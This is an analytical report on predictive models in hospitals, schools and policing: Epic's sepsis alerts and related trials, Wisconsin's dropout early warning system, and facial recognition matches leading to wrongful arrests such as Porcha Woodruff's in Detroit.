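Alert fatigue occurs when staff see so many false alarms that they stop giving alerts much attention, including the correct ones. Suppose a nurse checks every patient the model flags and finds nothing wrong in the first seven. The eighth has sepsis, but by then the nurse may finish another task before going to look. A model can therefore help fewer patients in its second year than in its first, even if its accuracy stays the same. The Michigan study inferred the burden on staff from the number of alerts and did not observe how they responded, so it can't show how much less attention they gave to alerts.

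Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it said the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

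The second point is partly persuasive, because a hospital might reasonably accept thousands of quick checks if early treatment saved even a few of those patients. The first is weaker. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6, and it would not have changed the AUC.

### Alerts that echo the doctor's suspicion

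A sepsis model can look accurate because its inputs reflect what clinicians already suspect. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and these orders go into the patient's record. Epic's first model used antibiotics as an input, so prescribing them could raise the score and trigger an alert for sepsis the doctor already suspected. In a test on old records, this alert counts as a success if it came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

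In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much later predictions affected the score of Epic's model. They rescored the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and excluded more of the later predictions each time.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases caught |
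|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians acted as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before clinicians had ordered any of these, when a warning would have been new information, the model predicted sepsis no better than guessing.

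Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 has other causes. Records contain less information for any model early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. So a drop of about 0.09 seems to come with predicting earlier, and the remaining 0.06 or so may reflect Epic's reliance on what clinicians had done. The method also took each patient's highest score, and a patient never suspected of sepsis can accumulate days of scores, any of which might be high. This makes the test hard, but the same problem occurs on real wards.

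An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published findings of positive effects on patients. Such effects are possible even with the scores in the table. For example, a doctor might order a lactate test as a precaution and forget about it, and an alert an hour later could still speed up treatment. But other evidence on timing is discouraging. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments, where the median warning time was zero minutes and 7.6% of alerts were correct.

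Sepsis alerts may come too late partly because of how sepsis is defined. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read case histories based on eight real patients and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis that developers often use to train models. A model that perfectly predicted, four hours ahead, when patients would meet this definition would still raise an alert three hours after the average clinician in the survey would have started antibiotics. However, real treatment probably starts later than the survey implies, because signs of sepsis are easier to notice in a written case history than on a busy ward.

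### Epic's second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version, which uses a more flexible kind of model and can be adjusted to each hospital's past data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

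| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

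The new version is a large improvement on the old one, which it beat on every measure at every site. Its accuracy hardly fell when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians acted, which matters because a warning that arrives hours before anyone orders a test gives clinicians time to respond.

Staff have to check four to eight patients for each case of sepsis, depending on the site. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but four in five of its alerts were false, mainly because fewer than 2% of the patients in its analysis had sepsis. With a condition that rare, even a small rate of false alarms among patients without sepsis produces more false alerts than true ones. If staff respond to every high score and check for sepsis within the next 12 hours, they need 21 to 35 checks for each case. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't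 make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The last row of the table shows another limitation. The model's scores are unreliable until a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without one. At Michigan, that was 30% of sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching 42% of all cases. The thresholds also differed so much between hospitals that one using another's could miss most cases or get far too many alerts. The study wasn't designed to find out whether fewer patients died.

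### COMPOSER and TREWS

Two other systems have been linked to fewer deaths. COMPOSER, a neural network developed at the University of California San Diego, predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead. If a patient differs too much from those in its training data, it marks the case as indeterminate and raises no alert. Its developers reported that this cut false alarms by 75%. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that passes uncertain cases to a language model, which checks for other explanations, such as heart failure or a blood clot in the lung.

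*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, in two emergency departments. The alerts went to nurses because they open patients' charts often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once. Nurses had to choose a response, and over half the time they chose to notify a doctor immediately. The model produced only about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, so alert fatigue was less of a risk.

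The study compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the COMPOSER alert was introduced with 1,152 from the 145 days after. In the later period, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with 11.4% expected without the alert, based on a statistical model that accounted for the season, earlier trends and how ill patients were. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) would mean 22 lives saved in five months. The share of patients who received the full recommended set of sepsis tests and treatments rose by five percentage points.

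The death rate was 10.3% before the alert and fell by only 0.8 points afterwards. The rest of the estimated 1.9-point reduction, which is more than half of it, depends on a prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. That prediction may be right, since the later period ran from December to April, when patients may have been sicker. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

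The alert may also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient. The figures above give about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the alert and 7.9 after it, an increase of roughly 10%. If the alert led doctors to test and treat more people with mild infections, some who would not otherwise have been counted would have met the definition of sepsis. Adding 10% more patients who were never likely to die would by itself lower a death rate of 10.3% to about 9.3%. Nothing in the study shows that this happened. Winter infections could explain the increase, and patients' organ function and lactate levels at the onset of sepsis were about the same in both periods. But comparisons of this kind can't rule out a change in who was counted.

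TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Its evaluation focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they got antibiotics. According to Boussina and colleagues, deaths, organ failure and length of stay were all lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert. The evaluation grouped patients by how clinicians responded to the alert, so it was neither a randomised trial nor a before-and-after comparison. Clinicians may respond faster on quiet shifts or to patients with clearer symptoms, who might do better anyway. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rated the study at serious risk of bias.

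Research on sepsis treatment in general gives another reason to be careful about COMPOSER's result. *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis* pooled studies of hospitals that introduced a standard treatment pathway. Deaths in hospital fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points, mainly in studies that looked back at old records. The prospective studies and the one randomised trial found no reduction in deaths. The review's explanation is that sepsis care was improving anyway and that hospitals identified patients differently before and after the change. These problems can produce an effect about the size of COMPOSER's 1.9-point reduction in deaths, although that reduction could still be real.

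### Randomised trials

Few randomized trials have tested sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of the 11 studies it covered measured the effect on patients or their care. The trials described in that review and in two reviews from 2026 had mixed results.

One study used Epic's original model in the emergency department of a single US centre. For 285 patients with sepsis, staff saw a warning flag and a pharmacist got an automatic message. Another 313 had standard care. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours with standard care. Over the next four weeks, patients spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital with the alerts, compared with 22.5 with standard care. So a model with a poor record elsewhere sped up treatment when the alert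 also went to the person who prepares the drugs. Kamran and colleagues cite an evaluation of the same model in which patients did not get antibiotics sooner. Alerting the pharmacist may explain the difference, but no one has tested this by assigning the flag and the message separately.

In a trial at a Thai hospital, a different model increased the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, because most patients there already got antibiotics quickly. An alert can save less time at a hospital like this than at one where patients wait three hours.

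A trial by Scott and colleagues, summarised in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, found that a sepsis alert tool had no material effect. About 39% of patients got early treatment with or without it. An older trial found fewer deaths and shorter stays, but it had only 142 patients, and small trials that find large effects often overestimate them.

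The trials therefore support the modest claim that some alerts in some hospitals get antibiotics to patients sooner. Whether alerts save lives is still uncertain. Researchers could find out with a large trial that switches the alert on at different hospitals in random order.

### What false alarms cost

In most of these studies, the headline results cover only patients who turned out to have sepsis. They leave out the people flagged by mistake, who usually outnumber the patients with sepsis. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure outcomes for patients without sepsis, such as harm from unneeded antibiotics.

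A false alarm may lead only to a nurse's visit and a blood test. If it leads to antibiotics, they can cause allergic reactions and gut infections, and their widespread use makes bacteria resistant to them. At Michigan, 87 of every 100 alerts from Epic's second version would be false at the threshold in the table. If doctors prescribed antibiotics after one in five of those false alerts, an invented rate, about 17 patients would get antibiotics they didn't need. The other 13 alerts would be for patients who had sepsis, some of whom would have been treated just as quickly without the alert. The real rate of unneeded prescriptions could be much lower if nurses filter the alerts well. Hospitals could measure it by counting antibiotic courses among flagged patients who never develop sepsis.

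False alarms also take staff time away from other patients. If the model misses many cases, some of those patients have sepsis but no alert, and the lack of an alert may wrongly reassure staff.

A false alarm can be recorded as a correct one. The four-site study defined sepsis as organ dysfunction together with a suspected infection, and it inferred suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If a patient's kidneys are failing for a reason unrelated to infection, and the alert prompts a doctor to order both as a precaution, the patient meets the definition and the alert counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. But all the sites had already used the old model, so the comparison can't show whether sepsis alerts in general have this effect.

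### Predictions that make themselves true

A false alarm recorded as sepsis makes a model look better than it is. It is worse when a prediction causes the harm it predicts, as in the radiotherapy example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once its predictions guide treatment. The same model can also be harmful, which they define as some group of patients doing worse than before.

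Suppose an intensive care unit treats 200 patients, 100 of them frail. With treatment, 80 of the stronger patients and 50 of the frail ones survive. Without it, only 30 of the frail patients would survive. Beds run short, so the unit starts to reserve them for patients whose predicted survival is above 60%.

The second half of the table shows the opposite case, a warning that works. Of 100 patients at high risk of dying from sepsis, 40 die, compared with 10 of 100 at low risk. After the hospital starts treating the high-risk patients earlier, 20 of them die instead of 40.

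| | Deaths before the model guided care | Deaths after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care withheld from the frail | 70 | 90 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Early treatment for high-risk sepsis patients | 50 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

In the first case the model looks more accurate after its use causes 20 deaths, and in the second it looks less accurate after its use prevents 20. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful model and might withdraw the useful one.

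Most sepsis alerts belong to the second type because they direct more care towards patients at high risk. The danger is greater with scores that help staff decide when treatment is futile or who gets a scarce machine. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook treatment that is expected to be futile. Sparing them is right if the treatment wouldn't have worked, but a prediction based on how patients fared under past treatment can't show that.

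In the intensive care example, the model predicts that 50% of frail patients will survive, but only 30% do. A hospital that compared predicted with actual survival would notice the mismatch, and the usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. The new version would predict 30%, which would match the records and make the decision to withhold care look better founded than before. To discover the mistake, the hospital would need to know how frail patients fare with treatment, which its recent records don't show.

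## Dropout warnings in Wisconsin schools

Schools that try to predict who will drop out can score pupils before high school starts, so they have years to act, while a sepsis alert gives hospital staff a few hours at best. Early warning systems for dropout spread through the United States after a 2001 education law led schools to collect more data, and by 2015 over half of public schools had one.

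There is little evidence that dropout warnings help. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, the schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Perdomo and colleagues used nearly a decade of Wisconsin records to study graduation itself.

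### The score and its three labels

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year the department trained new models on earlier cohorts whose graduation results it knew, then used them to score pupils in the middle grades. The models used over 40 features, including each pupil's attendance, test scores, suspensions, changes of school, race, disability and whether their family's income qualified them for free or cheaper school lunches. They also used features of the pupil's year group, such as its size and the share of pupils who were not white.

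The score, from 0 to 100, was meant to be a pupil's percentage chance of finishing high school within four years, so a low score meant a high risk. The department set the threshold at 78.5 and allowed for a margin of error, usually about 3 points. A pupil was "high risk" if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, "low risk" if the score minus the margin was above it, and "moderate risk" otherwise.

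| Label | Usual score | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Below 75.5 | 11% | Just under 70% |
| Moderate risk | 75.5 to 81.5 | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | Above 81.5 | 83% | Nearly 97% |

The department chose the 78.5 cutoff to balance the number of pupils in each category. This is a sensible way to manage counsellors' workload, but it doesn't take into account which pupils would benefit from help.

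The labels sorted pupils by risk. Among the roughly 215,000 pupils whose results Perdomo and colleagues could check, the score had an AUC of 0.80, better than the child-protection model in Colorado. Still, most pupils with a high-risk label graduated on time. By a rough calculation from the table, only about half of those who didn't graduate on time had that label. Many of the rest were in the low-risk group, because that group is very large, even though only 3% of its pupils didn't graduate on time.

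The scores were also far too pessimistic. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on time. But about 80% of non-white pupils with a score near 60 and white pupils with a score near 35 graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues call this error benign, because pupils with lower scores were still at higher risk and schools mainly needed the ranking. That seems right for a counsellor who works down a ranked list, but a counsellor who takes a score of 35 to mean that a pupil will probably not graduate on time is badly misinformed, because the pupil probably will.

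### Either side of the threshold

To find out whether the label helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the threshold, as Stevenson and Doleac did with defendants in Virginia. A pupil whose score plus margin came to 78.4 was labelled "high risk", while one at 78.6 was not. If the label leads schools to give useful help, pupils just below the threshold should graduate at a clearly higher rate than those just above it.

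The analysis covered 1,888 pupils within one point of the threshold, in districts where staff had logged on to the system at least once a year. Pupils on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds, and there was no sign that anyone had manipulated scores to move pupils across the threshold. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate label (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimate for the moderate label compared with the low one was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

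This result leaves open whether the system worked, although people often describe it as a finding that it didn't. An effect of 5 points would be large, about the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. Wisconsin has around 65,000 pupils in each grade, so about 7,000 a year got the high-risk label. If the effect at the threshold held for all of them, the system would have produced roughly 340 extra on-time graduates a year, but the interval runs from about 140 fewer to 830 more. The estimate also fell to 2.4 points when the researchers doubled the range of scores they included, which makes the 5-point estimate a little less believable.

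The comparison could miss some kinds of benefit. Staff could see the score as well as the label, and a counsellor who looked at the scores would have treated a 75.4 and a 75.6 alike, so the system might have helped both pupils without causing a jump at the threshold. Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the system's outputs helped to predict graduation once a model had all the pupil's other data. The outputs didn't help, as one would expect if they had no influence on what happened to pupils. But that test relies on the outputs varying more or less at random from year to year, and they may not have.

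### A label without a plan

Staff in about two thirds of districts logged on each year, so the system didn't fail for lack of users. Use was higher in large districts and in those with lower graduation rates. Counsellors mostly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

It is much less clear what schools did next. The department's guide recommended acting immediately for high-risk pupils and then turning to moderate-risk pupils, but schools didn't have to follow it. They could offer tutoring, counselling or something else. The department called the score a "starting point for inquiry", told schools to combine it with local knowledge, and let them set their own threshold. Liu and colleagues point out that schools had no prescriptive guidelines and that nobody collected data on which interventions they used.

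The journalist Todd Feathers requested the department's study of how middle-school principals saw the system. In *WI DPI and Midwest REL DEWS study*, Feathers (2023) quoted a 2016 working paper that had found only a weak link between the score and the interventions pupils received. If that was typical, a better model would have changed little, because a more accurate list doesn't give a school with one overworked counsellor any more staff.

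### What the school already tells you

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed to score individual pupils at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about the pupil's school, year group and district, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local incomes. For each model, they took the 11% of pupils in a test set of about 40,000 whose predicted outcomes were worst.

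| | All data | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores (standard deviations below the mean) | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The second model did nearly as well because Wisconsin's schools are so segregated by income and race. Most pupils at a given school had almost the same predicted chance of graduating, whatever their own records. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. At those five schools, over two thirds of pupils were Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualified for free or reduced-price lunches.

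The researchers conclude that targeting schools would raise the state's graduation rate as much as targeting individuals. Suppose an intervention adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate. Each model selects about 4,400 pupils from the test set, and nearly all of them could benefit from the intervention, so giving it to the pupils on either list would produce about 220 extra graduates.

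This depends heavily on the intervention working equally well for everyone on both lists. The full model's list contains about 1,700 pupils who won't graduate on time, compared with about 1,400 on the school-based list. If the intervention helped one in eight of these pupils graduate on time, the full model's list would lead to about 215 extra graduates and the school-based list to about 175. But pupils on the school-based list attend more and score higher, so they may be easier to help. Nobody has measured the effect of the interventions, so nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

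Targeting schools clearly disadvantages pupils who struggle at good schools. The school-based model missed about 10% of pupils in the test set even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these schools have fewer struggling pupils and more staff time for each. Targeting schools also allows improvements that no one can give to a single pupil, such as smaller classes and better buildings. The researchers caution against assuming the same would hold in a place like New York City.

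Mia Townsend, who went to schools on the north side of Milwaukee, reached a similar view without using statistics. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), she said the state should use its data to improve the environment in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling children.

### False alarms and race

Townsend had learned of the system from Feathers, who investigated it for The Markup, a technology news site. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) criticised the use of race as an input, and Feathers reported that false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white pupils.

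Perdomo and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite racial problem. Among pupils equally likely to graduate, white pupils had lower scores than non-white pupils. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached white pupils before non-white pupils who needed help just as much.

Both can be true because graduation rates differ so much between white and Black pupils. In 2019–20, over 94% of white pupils in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black pupils. The invented example below uses similar rates.

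| | White pupils | Black pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Won't graduate on time | 60 | 250 |
| Flagged among these | 40 | 200 |
| Will graduate on time | 940 | 750 |
| Flagged among these | 110 | 300 |
| Share of future graduates flagged | 12% | 40% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 73% | 60% |

Black pupils who are going to graduate are more than three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly flagged. Yet flags on Black pupils are correct more often than flags on white pupils. Fixing the problem that Perdomo and colleagues found would mean lowering non-white pupils' scores relative to white pupils' scores, which would wrongly flag even more Black pupils.

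Which problem is worse depends on what happens to the pupils who are labelled. If they get tutoring, a false alarm means some extra lessons, and the greater injustice is being ranked too low on the list to get them. If they get no help and their teachers expect less of them, every false alarm does harm, and Black pupils get more false alarms. The effect on graduation is uncertain, so the second possibility is hard to rule out.

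The pupils The Markup interviewed were surprised that the system existed, so probably few had been discouraged by knowing their own label. The labels could still have affected how staff treated them. Several pupils found the system demeaning once they heard about it. Christopher Lyons, a Black student who graduated from a high school in Kenosha in 2022, said it made students of colour feel "like they automatically have less". Kennise Perry thought that her schools had probably considered her high risk. She said that the people around students make the difference between those who make it and those who don't, and that she had people who cared about her and gave her a second chance. These are a few people's reactions, and no one has measured whether the labels lowered teachers' expectations.

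### The department's response

The department defended the system in a statement that PBS Wisconsin quoted in May 2023, saying it used the past to predict the future "all in order to change course in the present". This is a fair description of the aim, and it explains why a high-risk label should ideally prove wrong. It doesn't show whether the labels changed anything.

That question also matters legally. Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Markup (2023) that a US government body that treats people differently by race has to show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts seems to be a compelling interest, but the argument for using race is much weaker if the system doesn't prevent them.

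In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told school districts in a letter that it was pausing the system and a related one for college and career readiness. The data became unavailable on 12 October. The department said it wanted to explore tools that "meet the current needs of school staff", and its letter did not mention race or accuracy. The department asked schools to rely on local data instead. In August 2026 its website still listed the system as unavailable.

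### What Georgia State added to the prediction

Georgia State University also used alerts to find students who were going off track, but it paid people to respond to the alerts. It led a randomised trial of the MAAPS programme (Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success) at 11 large public universities. The trial began in 2016 with more than 10,000 students who had low incomes or were the first in their family to go to college. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, the evaluators' final report, gives the results after six years.

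| Students | Graduated with usual advising | Graduated with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 universities | 70% | 70% |
| Georgia State | 61% | 68% |
| Black students at Georgia State | 55% | 70% |
| Other students at Georgia State | 68% | 69% |

The rise of 7 percentage points happened at only one of the 11 universities, Georgia State, and the programme had no effect on average. If the programme did nothing anywhere, there would still be a chance of about 18% that at least one of the 11 would show a difference as statistically convincing as Georgia State's (p = 0.018). But Georgia State is where one would most expect an effect, because it designed the programme and ran it for six years, while the others stopped after three.

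Each student in the programme got a dedicated adviser. Most advisers started with no more than 150 students, far fewer than usual. They helped each student plan which courses to take and when, watched for alerts, and got in touch when something went wrong. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of the Georgia State advisers, notes that they used meetings as well as alerts to identify students who needed support. Over four years, advisers there had more than 20 interactions with the average student. Students prompted fewer than one of these on average, so the university started nearly all the contact.

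Most of the other universities delivered a weaker version of the programme. At eight of them, students kept their old adviser alongside the new one. Many students preferred the old one, and some of the old advisers questioned why the new ones were there. A few universities had no working alert system for the first half of the programme, and at others advisers had to search the data themselves. Six lost advisers or other staff by the end of the second year, which increased caseloads. *Long-Term Follow-Up of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, one of the trial's funders, reports that an earlier follow-up after four years also found no overall effect on degree completion.

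The Georgia State trial didn't test prediction separately from advising, though its result is sometimes cited as a success for prediction. Students in the comparison group also had advisers who used data and contacted them proactively, but less intensively. The 7-point difference is therefore closer to the effect of adding adviser time and follow-up at a university that already had good alerts. A trial could isolate the effect of the alerts by giving every student a dedicated adviser and turning on the alerts for a random half.

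The large gain among Black students is hard to explain. Ithaka S+R suggest that they benefited more partly because they got more of the programme, and the alerts did not use race. But Black students had only about 10% more interactions than other students (23.3 compared with 21.2), which seems too small a difference to explain a gain of 15 points for Black students and 1 point for the others. Black students also started with a lower graduation rate, so they had more room to improve. Because each arm had only about 200 Black students, their true gain could be much smaller than 15 points.

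### Whom to help first

Wisconsin's guide told schools to start with the pupils at highest risk. That rule worked badly for a much cheaper intervention, the financial-aid reminders at the City University of New York. These texts directed students to the aid form and to a campus office for help with it, and were most helpful to students with a moderate chance of filing it.

Athey and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same amount. A student's odds are the chance that they file divided by the chance that they don't. The 2017 rise in filing corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 1.28. The table applies that figure to three invented students.

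| Chance of filing without a reminder | Chance with a reminder | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 56% | 6 |
| 90% | 92% | 2 |

A student with a 10% predicted chance of filing probably has a bigger obstacle than forgetfulness, while a student at 90% was going to file anyway. Choosing the students most likely to file also worked fairly well in the experiment, probably because so few students filed on time that even the likelier ones often needed prompting.

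A risk score was still useful. When the researchers used a flexible machine learning method to estimate directly how much each student would gain from a reminder, the estimates were noisy, and a simple model based on the predicted chance of filing worked better for choosing whom to remind. But they could learn to target students with a middling chance of filing only because the university had sent reminders to some students at random. Wisconsin had years of scores and graduation records, but no comparable experiment to show which pupils its schools could help.

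The reminders experiment measured whether students filed by a deadline, a much smaller step than graduating. The effects of intensive advising may also not follow the same curve as those of a text message. Reminders had less effect on students who had already left college, and bringing them back would probably take more than a text.

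## Facial recognition matches and wrongful arrests

Police use facial recognition to identify an unknown person, whereas schools and hospitals use models to estimate what will happen to someone they already know. The facial recognition score measures how alike two faces look, and a false match leads police to investigate someone who may have no connection to the crime.

A typical search leads to an arrest like this:

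1. A detective takes a still image of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera. This is the probe image.
2. Software compares it with a database of photos, often mug shots from earlier arrests, and lists the most similar faces in order.
3. An analyst compares the faces by eye and picks one, or none.
4. The detective receives that person's name as an "investigative lead".
5. Officers show a witness a line-up, in which the person's photo appears among photos of other people, called fillers.
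6. If the witness picks the person, the detective asks for an arrest warrant, which a magistrate has to sign.
7. Officers make the arrest.

Police rules usually don't allow an arrest based on a match alone. Official policy in St Louis describes the results as "nonscientific" and forbids officers to use them as the sole basis for any decision, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Detroit's lead reports carry a warning that a result is "not to be considered a positive identification", according to an attachment to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Officers also need other evidence, but deciding what counts is difficult.

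### Searching ten million photos

Suppose facial recognition software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. The risk of a false match is tiny when it compares one suspect with one photo, but a search of ten million photos would produce about ten wrong candidates. If the culprit is in the database and the software finds them, the list also includes one correct candidate. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong. The police may be unable to tell which kind of list they have.

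A smaller database produces fewer false matches. At the same rate, searching 250,000 mug shots, roughly the size of the St Louis database, would produce a false match about once every four searches. But a smaller database is less likely to include the culprit.

Police could set a high threshold so that the software returns only very similar faces, but it would then find fewer people from blurred images. Investigators often use no threshold. In its tests, the US standards institute NIST distinguishes "identification", which uses a threshold, from "investigation", where the threshold is zero (NIST, 2021). With a threshold of zero, the software always returns the closest faces it has, however poor the resemblance.

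### Why a line-up may not catch the mistake

When the police find a suspect through facial recognition, a witness picking that person from a line-up is much weaker as independent evidence. The software flagged the person because they look like the culprit, and the witness may pick them for the same reason. "Of course they're going to pick him," the psychologist Gary Wells, who studies eyewitness mistakes, told the Post. If a detective had suspected the person because of phone records instead, the line-up would be a separate piece of evidence.

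Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of 100 leads are right and witnesses pick a guilty suspect from the line-up 60% of the time. The table shows what happens if they pick innocent suspects at different rates.

| Innocent suspect | Chance the witness picks them | Correct picks | Wrong picks | Share of picks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do | 10% | 48 | 2 | 4% |
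| Looks a lot like the culprit | 40% | 48 | 8 | 14% |
| Looks the same as the culprit to the witness | 60% | 48 | 12 | 20% |

In the last row, the line-up provides no evidence that a lead is right, because a fifth of the witnesses' picks are wrong, the same share as among the leads before it. But it still adds an eyewitness identification to the case file. A good memory doesn't solve the problem, because a witness who remembers the culprit's face well could find a lookalike more convincing.

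Evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face, such as fingerprints, phone locations or an alibi, is a better check than a line-up. Officers could keep the suspect from standing out in a line-up by using other faces from the same search as fillers. But under Detroit's rules, they should avoid fillers that similar, because even someone who knew the suspect might struggle to tell them apart.

A second analyst's opinion isn't independent either, since both analysts compare the same two faces. The software's ranking may also sway them, which is a form of automation bias. The Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners made more false matches with prints at the top of a computer's list.

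### Porcha Woodruff's arrest in Detroit

In January 2023 a man in Detroit told police that he had been carjacked at gunpoint after spending time with a woman he had just met. The next day a woman returned his stolen phone to a gas station, where a camera recorded her. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how these events led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who had nothing to do with the crime.

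The investigating officer, LaShauntia Oliver, sent images from the video for a facial recognition search. The images were low quality, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The search produced 73 candidates, which an analyst narrowed down to Woodruff. There is no evidence of how he did this, and no one knows whether the real suspect was in the database.

The victim then picked Woodruff from a line-up of six photos. He said he based his choice on having seen the woman in person for several hours, which would normally make him a fairly good witness. Woodruff's photo was an eight-year-old mug shot.

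After the first analyst chose Woodruff, a second analyst and a manager reviewed the comparison of faces and approved the lead. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant, based on a request that relied on the victim's identification. Police also had a lead that didn't depend on resemblance. They had arrested a man driving the stolen car, who gave a different name for the woman in the image and said she was a Facebook friend.

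Officers arrested Woodruff on the morning of 16 February. She was eight months pregnant, and Oliver realised at once that she couldn't be the woman in the video. Oliver said she had no power to disregard a valid warrant, but she told a superior, tried to reach the prosecutor's office, and told the magistrate that they had the wrong person. The magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff, who had contractions in custody, got out at 7 pm and went to hospital. The charges remained in place for another 19 days.

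Woodruff lost her lawsuit against Oliver in August 2025. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but found that Woodruff's arguments failed under current law. Courts assess a warrant mainly by what the officer wrote in the request, and Woodruff hadn't shown that Oliver knowingly or recklessly misled anyone. She also hadn't shown that an officer who knows of no evidence of innocence must look for some.

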